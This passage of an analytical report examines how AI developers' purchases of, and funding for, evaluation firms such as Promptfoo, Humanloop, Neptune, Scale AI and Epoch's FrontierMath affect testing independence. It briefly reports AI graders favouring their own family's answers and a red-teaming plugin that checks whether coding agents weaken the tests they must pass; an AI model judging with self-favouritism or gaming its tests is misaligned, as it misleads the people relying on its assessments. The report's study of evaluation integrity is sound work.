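With these true failure counts, the ranking reverses whenever the grader's detection rate for A is less than nine-tenths of its rate for B. If it detects 90% of B's failures, it puts A ahead unless it detects at least 81% of A's. A ranking is easiest to reverse when the true counts are close. If 200 attacks had succeeded against A, the same grader would have reported 140 failures, and B would still have come out ahead.

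All 151 reported failures are real, so reading them would not reveal the error to the customer. The missed failures are among the responses that passed, 30 out of 930 for A and 9 out of 919 for B. Reading a random 100 of each model's passes would turn up about three missed failures for A and one for B, and a difference that small could easily be chance. The customer could better check the results by having a second grader, from another developer, assess all 2,000 responses, and then reading the ones the two graders judge differently. This will not catch failures that both graders miss.

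The numbers are invented, but researchers have found that AI graders can favour their own answers and those of related models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models scoring summaries of news articles tended to rate their own higher than others, even when human readers judged them equally good. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of nine AI graders with those of human experts. Some graders, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave inflated scores to their own answers and to those of other models in the same family.

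These results make it plausible that an OpenAI grader would grade an OpenAI model too leniently in a red-team test, but they don't prove it. Both studies used models that are now old and measured answer quality, which is partly a matter of taste. Whether a chatbot revealed a policyholder's address is a more factual question, which leaves less room for bias. The risk is probably greater in borderline cases, such as a response that refuses a request but reveals half of what the attacker wanted. Two models with similar training may draw the line in the same place, in which case the grader will pass the borderline responses that the other model tends to give.

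Any such bias would also predate the purchase. Before the sale, Microsoft's guide to using Promptfoo with Microsoft's own scripting tool already required a grader from OpenAI or from Microsoft's service for OpenAI models. Promptfoo had no stake then in which developer's model did best, so it had every reason to fix any accidental bias towards OpenAI's models, but its owner would now benefit from that bias.

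The purchase gave OpenAI an opportunity to bias the results, but nobody has shown that the results are biased. To show this, someone would have to get people to grade responses from OpenAI's and rivals' models without knowing which model wrote them, then compare the default grader's errors for each developer. A university or a large customer could do this without OpenAI's help, because users can see the grader's instructions and keep the responses.

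### The project before and after the sale

A buyer that wanted to weaken the open-source tool could change its licence, release fewer updates or drop support for rivals' models. The table compares figures from before and after the sale.

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | MIT | MIT |
| Versions published | 333 by August 2025 | 411 by the end of May 2026 |
| Weekly downloads | 27,000 in August 2025 | 228,000 in spring 2026 |
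| People able to publish new versions | 4 | 5 |
| Other developers' models | Supported | Supported |
| Default models for attacks and grading | OpenAI | OpenAI, or Promptfoo's hosted service |
| Written rules for running the project | None listed | None listed |

OpenAI has so far kept its promise about the licence, which is the easiest of its promises to check. The project page still showed the MIT licence in April 2026, and a personal copy of the code from August had the same licence.

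Releases have continued too, though perhaps at a slower pace. Socket, a company that checks open-source packages, listed 333 versions in its *promptfoo* record in August 2025, or about twelve a month since the first release. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed 411 by the end of May 2026, or about eight a month since August. Most of that second period came before the sale, so OpenAI can't have caused most of the slowdown.

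The number of commits, which are saved changes to the code, shows a similar pattern. The project had a total of 8,187 commits by April 2026, an average of roughly 230 a month over three years. The personal copy from August had 8,699, or about 130 a month since April. The continued commits show that OpenAI hasn't abandoned the project, but the lower rate isn't enough to show that it is putting in less effort. The copy's owner may not have updated it for a while, so the real pace may have been faster, and commits vary a lot in size.

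Downloads of Promptfoo rose about eightfold between August 2025 and spring 2026, according to Socket. Many downloads come from automated systems that install the package each time they run, so the number of users did not necessarily grow as much. Still, there is no sign that many users left because of the new owner. The rise also came before June, when OpenAI began sending its own customers to Promptfoo.

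Before the sale, Promptfoo added rivals' models quickly. Promptfoo (2025) added support for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in a release of 24 November, and other releases that winter added models from Google and Amazon. In June 2026 Promptfoo still described its tool as a way to compare GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. A long delay in supporting a rival's new model would be an early sign of neglect, and outsiders could measure it from release dates. A subtler form of neglect would be to support the model but not fix faults in how the tool handles its responses.

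The team has also kept writing attacks. The current plugin list includes a group that tests coding agents, for example by checking whether an agent weakens the tests it is supposed to pass. The release notes from July 2025 to January 2026 don't mention this group, so the team probably finished it around the time of the sale or later.

The Next Web counted more than 248 contributors at the time of the sale. That total cannot fall, so a later count would not show whether outsiders had lost interest. The share of accepted changes that come from people outside OpenAI would be a better measure.

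Those outsiders have no formal say in the project. In June 2026 Ecosyste.ms listed a guide for contributors, a code of conduct and a security policy, but no governance document or roadmap. It had listed no governance document in May 2024 either. A small company controlled the project, and OpenAI acquired that control when it bought the company.

Ecosyste.ms also counted 1,947 forks in June 2026. On GitHub, the site that hosts the code, a fork can be any copy that a user makes, often just to propose a change. A rival version of Promptfoo would need its own name, maintainers and releases, and there is no sign of one. Users may be satisfied with OpenAI's conduct, or they may see little point in a copy that lacks the hosted attacks.

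### OpenAI's other testing products

OpenAI used to offer customers its own evaluation product, Evals, which ran on its platform. On 3 June, less than three months after buying Promptfoo, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would close Evals on 30 November and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement.

Customers who follow this advice may well gain more control over their tests and results. Evals kept these on OpenAI's platform, while Promptfoo users can keep them in files on a computer and take them elsewhere. Support for rivals' models is no reason to prefer Evals, although Evals could already test models from Google and Anthropic. OpenAI paid for a limited amount of this testing, according to its *Evaluate external models*.

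The move takes some work. In its migration guide, OpenAI explains how to rebuild the tests by hand and warns customers to check any AI grader they recreate before relying on it. In *Deprecation notice*, on OpenAI's forum, a customer called cboisen asked where to find an export button that the guide was supposed to describe.

OpenAI also sells large companies a managed service for testing AI applications and agents. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes the service as offering more support for coordination, review and reporting than a tool that one person runs alone, and recommends Promptfoo to people who want an open-source tool. OpenAI does not say whether the service uses Promptfoo's code, although that would be an obvious use for the code. If it does, outsiders may be able to examine the default grader only in the free tool.

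The terms also make the managed service a poor tool for independent evaluators. Customers may submit only code and other assets that they own or have clear permission to test. They may not use the service to look for weaknesses in open-source or other third-party code without OpenAI's written permission. There are good reasons for this rule, since criminals could also use the service to find weaknesses, but it lets OpenAI decide who may examine other people's software with its product. The MIT licence for Promptfoo's code has no such condition.

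### Whether the purchase has made OpenAI's models safer

What OpenAI and Promptfoo have published so far about the deal and the products that followed includes no example of a flaw in an OpenAI model that the Promptfoo team found and OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI's decision to replace Evals with Promptfoo shows that it takes the tool seriously as a product, but not that a model became safer. A system card, the report that a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards, would be the best place for such an example and could also show how the repaired model did on new attacks.

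OpenAI could use Promptfoo without owning it. In April 2026 the project page listed both OpenAI and Anthropic as users, and Anthropic owns no part of it. Any benefit of ownership must come from something ordinary users don't get, such as having Promptfoo's staff work on unreleased models or help design those models' training.

OpenAI could, for example, train its models to resist the attacks that succeed against customers' chatbots. Promptfoo's team has seen how AI applications fail in many industries. The benefit would probably be greatest for prompt injection and data leaks, which the tool mainly tests for. It would be smaller for the most dangerous capabilities. Promptfoo has a plugin that tests whether models will help with chemical and biological weapons, but a handful of automated requests can't replace months of work by specialists.

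The most useful material for such training would be the attacks and responses that pass through the hosted service. They are also the data Anthropic's customers have most reason to keep from OpenAI. To get the safety benefit without losing their trust, OpenAI could ask customers for permission, use only the attacks and not the responses from rivals' models, and publish what it did.

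## Team hires and purchases that closed a product: Humanloop, Context.ai and Neptune

Customers of Humanloop, Context.ai and Neptune lost their software when a frontier developer took on the people who made it, unlike Promptfoo's users, who kept theirs after OpenAI bought the company. OpenAI hired Context.ai's founders in April 2025, Anthropic hired most of Humanloop's team that August, and OpenAI agreed to buy Neptune in December.

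### Humanloop

Raza Habib, Peter Hayes and Jordan Burgess founded Humanloop in 2020 as a spinout from University College London. Data Phoenix's *Humanloop's team joins Anthropic as competition in the enterprise AI market tightens* names Duolingo, Gusto and Vanta among its customers. Humanloop stored every version of the prompts that told a customer's AI application how to behave. Customers could also build a dataset of inputs paired with the outputs they wanted, and run several prompts on it to see which did best.

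An insurer might rewrite its claims chatbot's prompt to stop it from promising payments. With Humanloop, the insurer could run the same 200 questions through the old and new versions to see whether the new one also refused to answer ordinary questions. It could also use those questions to choose between two developers' models. Humanloop had no model of its own to sell, which helped with that choice.

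Humanloop told its customers about the closure before the hiring of its team was public. On 17 July 2025 it emailed users that it would close the platform on 8 September, 53 days later. BillinghamJ (2025), in *Tell HN*, posted the email on the forum Hacker News and remarked that nothing seemed to be public yet. Humanloop (2025) published its own notice on 13 August, 26 days before the closure, having stopped billing customers on 30 July. In its migration guide, Humanloop (2025) said it had tried to give as much notice as possible "whilst working through legal constraints".

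Humanloop called the deal "our acquisition" in its notice, but Anthropic maintained that it had bought neither the company's assets nor its intellectual property. About a dozen engineers joined Anthropic along with the founders, according to Data Phoenix. The difference mattered little to customers, because the product closed either way. It could matter to a merger authority, although hiring a team does not always avoid merger control. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) notes that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority treated Microsoft's hiring of staff from the AI startup Inflection as a merger.

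Humanloop's customers could export nearly everything they had stored, including their test datasets, graders, evaluation results, application logs and every version of their prompts. The export tool saved the data in common text formats. Humanloop planned to delete any remaining customer data from its servers and backups.

A customer that exported its data in time therefore kept its test records, but could not easily compare them with new results. PromptLayer, a competitor, told arriving customers to rebuild their graders on its platform and run a new baseline test. A rebuilt grader may be stricter or more lenient than the old one. In an invented example, the insurer's old grader passed 176 of the chatbot's 200 answers, or 88%. After the move, the new grader passes 184 of 200 answers from an updated chatbot, or 92%. But the new grader also passes 186 of the old answers, so the higher score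 came from the change of grader and not from an improvement in the chatbot.

This check needs only the old answers, which were in the exported logs. A customer that had saved its scores but not its logs would have to rerun the old chatbot while the developer still offered the old model.

Within two days of BillinghamJ's post, people from Humanloop's competitors Agenta, LangWatch, PromptLayer and Orq.ai had replied with offers of help. Weights & Biases then published *How to migrate from Humanloop to W&B Weave* in August, with instructions for moving prompts, datasets, graders and past evaluations. Humanloop's customers had substitutes, but it is not publicly known which ones Duolingo, Gusto and Vanta chose.

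Each closure did limited damage by itself, but customers had a harder time finding a substitute that would stay independent and available for several years. Customers that moved to Promptfoo had OpenAI as their supplier within a year. Those that chose OpenAI's own Evals product had to plan a second move less than a year after the first, when OpenAI announced that it would close Evals too.

### Context.ai

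Henry Scott-Green and Alex Gamble, who had both worked at Google, founded Context.ai in 2023 and raised $3.5 million. Their software sorted and tagged users' conversations with a company's chatbot, so that the company could see what users asked about and where the chatbot did badly. An insurer, for example, might have learned that many customers asked about flood damage and seldom got a useful answer.

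Context.ai announced on 15 April 2025 that its founders would join OpenAI and it would wind down its products. Goel (2025) reported in *OpenAI hires team behind GV-backed AI eval platform Context.ai* that OpenAI declined to give the terms. Context.ai had six employees in August 2023, and Mezha reported that it was unclear how large the team had since become or whether everyone would join OpenAI.

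News reports of the Context.ai deal gave no closing date and mentioned no export tool, so the loss to customers is hard to measure. It was probably small, because the conversations Context.ai analyzed came from customers' own applications. Most customers could have kept the originals and lost only the tags and trends that Context.ai had added.

### Neptune

Neptune's software instead monitored models during training. Training a large model can take weeks of expensive computing, and a fault may waste much of it. According to TechInformed, Neptune recorded thousands of measurements from the model's layers, the successive stages that process its input. If the model's error rate suddenly jumped, a researcher could look for the layer where the trouble began, go back to an earlier saved copy and try again with different settings.

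Humanloop and Context.ai helped companies judge whether applications built on finished models worked as intended, while Neptune helped model developers judge whether training was going well. OpenAI therefore gained mainly faster research and fewer wasted training runs from Neptune. OpenAI (2025) expected Neptune's team to help it "learn more from each experiment".

Safety work could benefit as well. If OpenAI ran a safety test on each saved copy of a model and recorded the scores alongside the other measurements, its researchers could see when in training a harmful behavior appeared. But someone would still have to write a test that detects the behavior.

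Neptune had 60 staff when OpenAI announced on 3 December 2025 that it was buying the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) reports that OpenAI paid in stock and had already used the software for more than a year. OpenAI did not disclose the price, which The Information put at less than $400 million. Neptune's other customers included Samsung, Roche and HP.

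Neptune's customers had about three months to leave, much longer than Humanloop's. Neptune (2025) offered refunds for unused service and promised not to transfer customers' content or personal data to OpenAI. That promise mattered because training records can reveal a good deal about how a company builds its models. Neptune shut the hosted service on 6 March 2026, a day later than planned, and permanently deleted the data on it. Customers who ran the software on their own computers could keep using it until their licences expired, but without official support, according to Neptune's *FAQ* (2026).

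Neptune's *Migration overview* describes a tool that saved customers' records and could load them into seven other products, including MLflow, Weights & Biases and Comet. Neptune's customers could compare results over time more easily than Humanloop's could. A model's error rate comes from the customer's own training program, so it stays the same in any product, whereas a chatbot's score depends on the grader.

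The greater loss was a supplier that served many model builders. Before the purchase, OpenAI and its competitors could buy the same tool. OpenAI will now keep developing it for its own use, while other companies must rely on other products on the market.

### Whether these were killer acquisitions

Economists call a purchase a "killer acquisition" when an established company makes it solely to end the target's innovation projects and head off future competition (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, *Killer Acquisitions*, 2021).

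A made-up example shows why this can be profitable. A company earns $100 million from a drug, and a startup is developing a substitute that would cost $20 million to finish and earn the startup $40 million. The startup plans to finish it, and the competition would cut the older drug's earnings to $50 million. If the company owned both drugs, it would earn $110 million, so it would gain only $10 million from spending $20 million on the new drug and would stop the project. But it would pay up to $50 million for the startup to avoid losing that much to competition. The project is worth only $20 million to the startup's owners, so both sides profit from a sale that ends it, and patients lose a treatment.

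To find out how often this happens, Cunningham and colleagues followed 16,015 drug projects that began between 1989 and 2010, even when they changed owners. They counted an acquired project as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same disease through the same biological mechanism. After a purchase, overlapping projects had a 13.4% chance of showing any development activity in a given year, which was 23.4% lower than the 17.5% chance for other acquired projects. Before the purchase, the two groups had developed at similar rates.

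They then estimated how many buyers had meant to kill the project. Overlapping projects continued at a rate of 13.4%, compared with a normal rate of 17.5%. If a share *n* of overlapping projects had no chance of continuing and the rest continued at the normal rate, then 13.4 = (1 − *n*) × 17.5, which makes *n* 23.4%. Overlapping projects were 22.7% of all acquired projects, so about 5.3% of all acquisitions were killer acquisitions. Using projects that nobody had acquired as the comparison raises the estimate to 7.4%.

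Other findings make a deliberate motive more likely. The drop in development was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs, where an established company has the most to lose. Overlapping deals clustered just below the US notification threshold. Buyers didn't seem to want the staff, since only 22% of the inventors moved to the buyer, and those who did produced about 30% fewer patents than before.

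Anthropic hired most of Humanloop's engineers and researchers but did not take the rights to its product, which a company trying to keep the product off the market would probably have wanted. Closing it would also have protected very little, because so many similar products were on sale.

Context.ai is a closer fit, because OpenAI had its own evaluation product, Evals. But Context.ai was a tiny company in a crowded market, and OpenAI later closed Evals, so it is hard to believe that Evals earned profits worth protecting this way.

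Neptune does not fit the definition, since OpenAI sold no competing product and wanted to keep using Neptune's product. The more relevant worry is foreclosure, in which a company buys a supplier and its rivals can no longer get what they need. Neptune's own list of replacements suggests that rivals could still find similar tools elsewhere, though perhaps not ones as good.

A developer might also hire a team to keep it away from a rival. Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding, and in their model it can be profitable even when the startup competes with neither company. For example, a team might cost $10 million and add only $6 million to a developer's profits, a loss of $4 million. But if the developer doesn't hire the team, there may be an even chance that a rival hires it, makes better use of it and reduces the developer's profits by $15 million. That is an average loss of $7.5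 million, so the developer loses less by hiring the team, even if it has little use for it.

In the model, hoarding is most likely when there are few competitors and one of them discovers the team before the others do. There are few frontier developers, but Humanloop was five years old and well known in its field, so Anthropic was hardly the first to notice it. OpenAI did see Neptune's value early because it had worked with the team. But it would also have learned from that work that the team suited its needs, and hoarding is a problem mainly when the team would be more useful elsewhere.

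Closures are also common after technology deals, so they are weak evidence of motive. *Trends in Big Tech's acquisition strategies* (Bottan and Gautier, 2025) covers 56 AI companies that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft bought between 2015 and 2021. The products of 46 of them, or 82%, had closed, compared with about 61% for these buyers' acquisitions in all industries. Bottan and Gautier think this is probably because buyers of AI companies care more about the technology than the product.

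*Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) studied more than 1,000 purchases by eight large technology companies. After a purchase, other companies cited the startup's patents more often than comparable patents, which suggests that the buyers were not suppressing the technology. But most of the startups had no patents, so this is only weak reassurance about a software company like Humanloop.

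### What the teams did next

The best argument for these hires is that a small team can help many more people from inside a large developer. Anthropic has far more business customers than Humanloop had, so if the former Humanloop team improved even one of Anthropic's testing tools, more companies might benefit than ever used Humanloop. But what the team has built at Anthropic is not publicly known.

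McKay reports in *OpenAI Acqui-hires Context.ai Team to Boost Model Evaluation Efforts* that after the Context.ai deal, Scott-Green's LinkedIn profile described him as an OpenAI product manager "building evals". If he and Gamble worked on OpenAI's Evals, their work probably reached more developers than Context.ai did. But OpenAI scheduled Evals to close less than 20 months after hiring them.

Neptune's tools used to serve many companies and now serve only OpenAI. In *We are joining OpenAI*, Neptune's founder wrote that the team would keep helping researchers "monitor, debug, and evaluate frontier models" (Niedźwiedź, 2025). OpenAI was already a customer and could use Neptune for this, so the purchase added the team's full attention and closer integration with OpenAI's own systems. That may well help OpenAI find faults earlier, but it gives no one outside OpenAI a new evaluation tool.

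Developers may not keep these teams for long, either. Ederer and colleagues found that, on average, fewer than half of an acquired company's employees still worked for the buyer three years later. Those who leave may start new testing companies, but by then their former customers will have had to rebuild their tests elsewhere.

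## Influence without a full purchase: Scale AI and FrontierMath

Humanloop, Context.ai and Neptune closed their products after a developer took on their staff. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, but Scale AI still sells data and publishes tests of AI models. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, involved no purchase of shares. OpenAI paid the research organisation Epoch AI to produce the problems, then announced its own model's score on them.

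### Scale AI before Meta's investment

Scale started in 2016 and grew by supplying labelled data, which is examples that people have written, marked or corrected for training models. The work required more skill as models improved. *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), a Reuters report carried by Ada Derana, describes a workforce that included historians and scientists, and annotations priced at up to $100 each. Scale's revenue in 2024 was $870 million, most of it from companies that build generative AI models. Google, the largest customer, spent about $150 million.

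These customers often had to show Scale proprietary data and unreleased products. Even without seeing these, a supplier asked for 5,000 worked answers to tax law questions can guess what the developer's next model will be good at. Competing developers could all use Scale because it had no frontier model of its own.

In 2023 Scale AI set up a research group, the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL), which later published rankings of models. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* describes the first four, which covered writing code, using Spanish, following detailed instructions and solving fifth-grade mathematics problems. The rankings included 11 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Scale kept the questions private. It also sold a testing product and named OpenAI and the US defence department's digital and AI office among its users.

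Scale was therefore ranking the models of companies that paid it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, warns of this conflict of interest when companies that supply data also run private evaluations. Google alone provided about 17% of Scale's revenue in 2024, which exceeds the thresholds for dependence on one client that Brundage and colleagues noted in other fields. But Scale's customers competed with each other, so if it had ranked Google's models too highly, it would have risked losing business from OpenAI and Meta.

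In February 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute chose Scale as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, FedScoop reported. The institute and SEAL would design tests together, possibly in mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer could then have Scale test its model once and share the results with the institute and its counterparts in other countries. Scale presented this as a way for governments to get testing from "independent entities" without building their own facilities.

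Developers could choose whether to take part and whether to share their results with the institute. A developer could keep a bad result from the government, so the agreement would have given the public only limited assurance even if Scale had stayed neutral.

### What Meta bought and what Scale promised

Scale announced Meta's investment on 12 June 2025, four months after the agreement with the institute. Meta invested $14.35 billion, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale. Most news reports round this to $14.3 billion. The deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion, about twice its earlier value. Meta's shares have no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025).

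Meta also agreed to buy more of Scale's data and hired Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Wang kept a seat on Scale's board. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale's 'AI Whisperer' Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025) valued Wang's cash and shares in the deal at more than $5 billion.

Scale tried to reassure its customers within a week. Lennon and Levinson (2025) promised in *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* that Meta would get no access to Scale's internal systems or to other customers' confidential information. They also said that Scale would keep each customer's data separate, that Wang would take no part in daily management, and that Scale's rules provided for directors to recuse themselves from matters where they had a conflict of interest. Jason Droege, Scale's new interim chief executive, told Bloomberg that Meta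 would have no preferential access to anything (*Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal*, 2025). In a letter to customers, he also promised that Scale would keep publishing "unbiased leaderboards".

The promises about data were fairly specific, but the promise about leaderboards included no new safeguard, such as an outside check of the private questions or a rule that Scale would stop ranking Meta's models.

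### Which customers left

Meta's main rivals began to leave almost at once. The table shows what Reuters and Bloomberg reported in June 2025.

| Customer | Business with Scale | Reported response | Reasons that predate the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $150m in 2024 and $200m planned for 2025 | Planned to move all its key contracts | Had been seeking other suppliers for more than a year |
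| OpenAI | A small fraction of its data needs | Phasing out its work with Scale | Wanted more specialised data than Scale could provide |
| Microsoft | – | Backing away | – |
| xAI | – | Looking to leave | – |

OpenAI is the only one of the four that confirmed its decision; the other reports rest on unnamed sources. OpenAI's account is the least helpful for measuring the effect of Meta's stake, because a spokesperson said the company had begun winding down the work before the deal (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). Right after the announcement, OpenAI's chief financial officer had indicated that it would keep using Scale. The stake may have hastened OpenAI's departure but was not the original reason for it.

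Google's case is stronger evidence. Google had wanted more suppliers for some time, but it still planned to spend a third more on Scale in 2025 than in 2024. In the week of the deal, it held talks with several of Scale's competitors.

Customers left Scale because it might pass their secrets to Meta, although nobody had shown that it had. This was reasonable because other suppliers were available and a leak might never come to light. Scale's competitors quickly advertised themselves as neutral, and they had an interest in making the exodus sound large. Labelbox's chief executive expected the company to gain hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue by the end of the year, and Handshake's said that demand had tripled overnight.

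Scale cut about 14% of its staff roughly a month after the deal. In December 2026 it cut dozens more jobs from the team that serves AI developers, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal still lists OpenAI and Google among the developers whose models this team helps improve, so some of their work with Scale may have continued or resumed.

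Scale lost a good deal of business when Meta's rivals stopped trusting it, but the company as a whole has survived by selling more to other kinds of customers. It builds AI applications for businesses and governments, and in July 2026 it expected this work to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). Its revenue target for 2026 is more than $1 billion, above what it earned before Meta invested.

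### How shares without votes can affect neutrality

A shareholder without votes cannot elect directors or dismiss the chief executive, but Scale's former chief executive, Wang, took a senior job at its investor, Meta, and stayed on Scale's board. *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026) describes Wang as both Scale's chair and Meta's chief AI officer. Wang could leave the room whenever the board discusses Google and still learn from Scale's overall budget that a large customer has stopped ordering a certain kind of data. Rules about future board meetings also cannot remove Wang's knowledge of what Scale's customers were doing up to June 2025.

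Meta also hired heavily from Scale for its safety and evaluations team, according to Business Insider's *Meta raids Google DeepMind and Scale AI for its all-star superintelligence team* (2025). People from the company that ranked Meta's models were now helping Meta evaluate them. That may well have improved Meta's own testing, but if any of them had seen SEAL's private questions, Meta employed people who knew what its models would be tested on.

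Scale's dependence on Meta's money is a separate problem. Suppose Meta had bought $150 million of Scale's $870 million in sales, or 17%. If Google then left with its own $150 million and Meta doubled its orders, Meta's share would rise to 34% ($300 million of $870 million). The figures for Meta are invented, but its share very likely rose, because it promised to buy more while its rivals were buying less. The customers who left to protect their secrets from Meta therefore made Scale more dependent on it, at least until Scale's applications business had grown.

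A minority stake can be worse for neutrality than a full purchase in one respect, because the investor bears only part of the damage to the tester's reputation. Suppose, hypothetically, that misusing a rival's data would bring Meta $100 million and cost Scale $150 million in lost business. If Meta owned all of Scale, it would lose $50 million overall, which would give it a financial reason not to misuse the data. With a 49% stake, it would bear only $73.5 million of Scale's loss and gain $26.5 million overall. A company with no stake would gain the full $100 million, but would be much less likely to get the data.

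In its *FTC Letter on Meta Scale transaction* (2025), the advocacy group Public Knowledge argued to the Federal Trade Commission that Meta would have substantial control over Scale despite the form of the deal, and could cut its rivals off from labelled data or make them pay more for it. But the rivals were leaving Scale before Meta had any need to shut them out. They found other suppliers quickly, which suggests that Scale was less essential than the letter assumes, though moving the work probably took time and money.

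Customers could easily see that Wang and other staff had gone to Meta. They could only guess how much Scale's dependence on Meta was growing, because Scale does not publish what each customer pays. They had almost no way to tell whether information had leaked. Scale pointed to outside security tests and certificates, which can check whether Meta's employees have passwords to Scale's systems but do not cover conversations between former colleagues. Customers could still stop sending data, and several did.

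Readers of the leaderboards had less protection. An insurer that consults SEAL's rankings before choosing a model for its claims chatbot pays Scale nothing, so it has no contract to cancel. If Meta's models rose in the rankings after June 2025, the insurer could compare SEAL's results with someone else's. But fair rankings can differ because they test different skills, and the insurer could not read SEAL's private questions to check whether a discrepancy came from that or from bias. Scale's customers left over a threat to confidentiality, so their departure put little pressure on Scale to keep its grading fair.

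### Scale's evaluation and government work since the deal

Scale has expanded its evaluation work since Meta invested. In September 2025 it launched SEAL Showdown, which ranks models by the votes of users in more than 100 countries and breaks down the results by region, profession and age, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). In March 2026 it extended SEAL into a larger research group called Scale Labs. That August, Scale Labs published a test of 16 AI systems on 750 real patient cases. Up to a fifth of the systems' correct verdicts relied on an investigation that the case writers had forbidden.

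Meta's rivals still use some of this work. *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI now recommends one of Scale's benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro, in place of an older test of programming ability. OpenAI had chosen to stop buying data from Scale. Buying labelled data required it to reveal its plans, but it can run the published part of a benchmark on its own computers without Meta learning anything. Anyone can also read the published problems and check the grading, so such a benchmark depends less on its maker's neutrality than a private leaderboard does.

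Governments also still work with Scale. In October 2025, four months after the deal, Scale AI (2025) announced a new agreement with South Korea's AI Safety Institute to cooperate on evaluation. The US defence department is still a customer. These governments do not compete with Meta, so they have less to fear from a leak than Google does. They have reason to care about biased results, but a defence department testing an application for its own use can set the questions itself.

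It is not publicly known which developers, if any, had Scale test their models under its agreement with the US institute. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities in June 2025, the same month Meta invested in Scale. After the investment, a rival of Meta would have had to give an unreleased model to a company Meta half owned to use the service, and it could test directly with the government instead.

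### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, that a computer can check and that a model is very unlikely to guess. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

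On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems. Around the same time, Epoch updated its FrontierMath paper to thank OpenAI for its support. Until then, the public had not known that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and the new acknowledgement did not make clear that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions.

The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, after someone complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about it. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six major contributors had been unaware that OpenAI would have access that other developers lacked. Most were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

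Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and Besiroglu thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told some contributors, though not systematically, that it had funding from an AI company, but it had not named the company. In a fuller statement later that month, Epoch said that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. There was only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on them.

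A computer program checks each answer, so Epoch could not bias the grading much. The worry was about OpenAI's access to the problems. Even without training a model on the solutions, a developer can get a modest advantage by testing several versions on the problems and announcing the best result.

To guard against this, Epoch set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If Epoch chooses these at random, a model should score about as well on them as on the other 250, unless it has memorised solutions, in which case it should score much worse on the 50.

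The 50 held-out problems are enough to catch blatant cheating but not a small advantage. Suppose a model solves 75 of the 250 problems that OpenAI has seen in full (30%) and 10 of the 50 held-out ones (20%). If the model had no advantage on either set, a gap of at least ten percentage points would still arise by chance about 15% of the time. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, the gap would have to reach roughly 13 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

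Epoch was still preparing the held-out set when OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote in January that he personally believed the score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

Epoch tested o3 after its public release in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. The drop from 25% does not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or better supporting software in December, and the two tests used different selections of problems. Because Epoch was free to run the test and publish a result that was awkward for its funder, outsiders learned that the public model scored much lower than the announcement had led many of them to expect.

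### What disclosure could repair

Share ownership is a poor guide to how much a developer can restrict what a tester reveals. OpenAI never owned any of Epoch, and Meta did not pay specifically for SEAL's rankings. But Epoch could not tell its own contributors who its client was, so it had less editorial independence during its contract than Scale's public statements suggest Scale had.

After Epoch disclosed OpenAI's role, readers could treat o3's first score with more caution, and mathematicians could decide whether to write more problems. The disclosure came too late to give earlier contributors that choice, and it did not show whether OpenAI had kept a verbal promise about training. Only OpenAI's own records could settle that question, but the held-out problems and Epoch's later test gave outsiders some evidence about the model itself.

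Meta's stake in Scale was public from the day of the deal, which helped Google protect itself but did not make Scale more neutral. To restore confidence in its rankings, Scale could let an outside body inspect its private questions and regrade a sample of the answers, or it could stop ranking Meta's models. It would probably have to remove Meta's chief AI officer from its board to restore confidence in its handling of secrets, and even then Meta would keep its shares and Scale's former employees.

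Epoch had an easier task because it could write new problems. In 2025 it added a harder set of 50, again with OpenAI's funding, and withheld 20 of them from OpenAI. In 2026 it introduced a collection of problems that mathematicians had not solved, chosen so that a computer could check a proposed solution. A funder couldn't get early access to the answers because nobody had them. It could still influence which problems were included, so readers would need to know who paid for the collection.

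## What happened to open-source security tools after a sale

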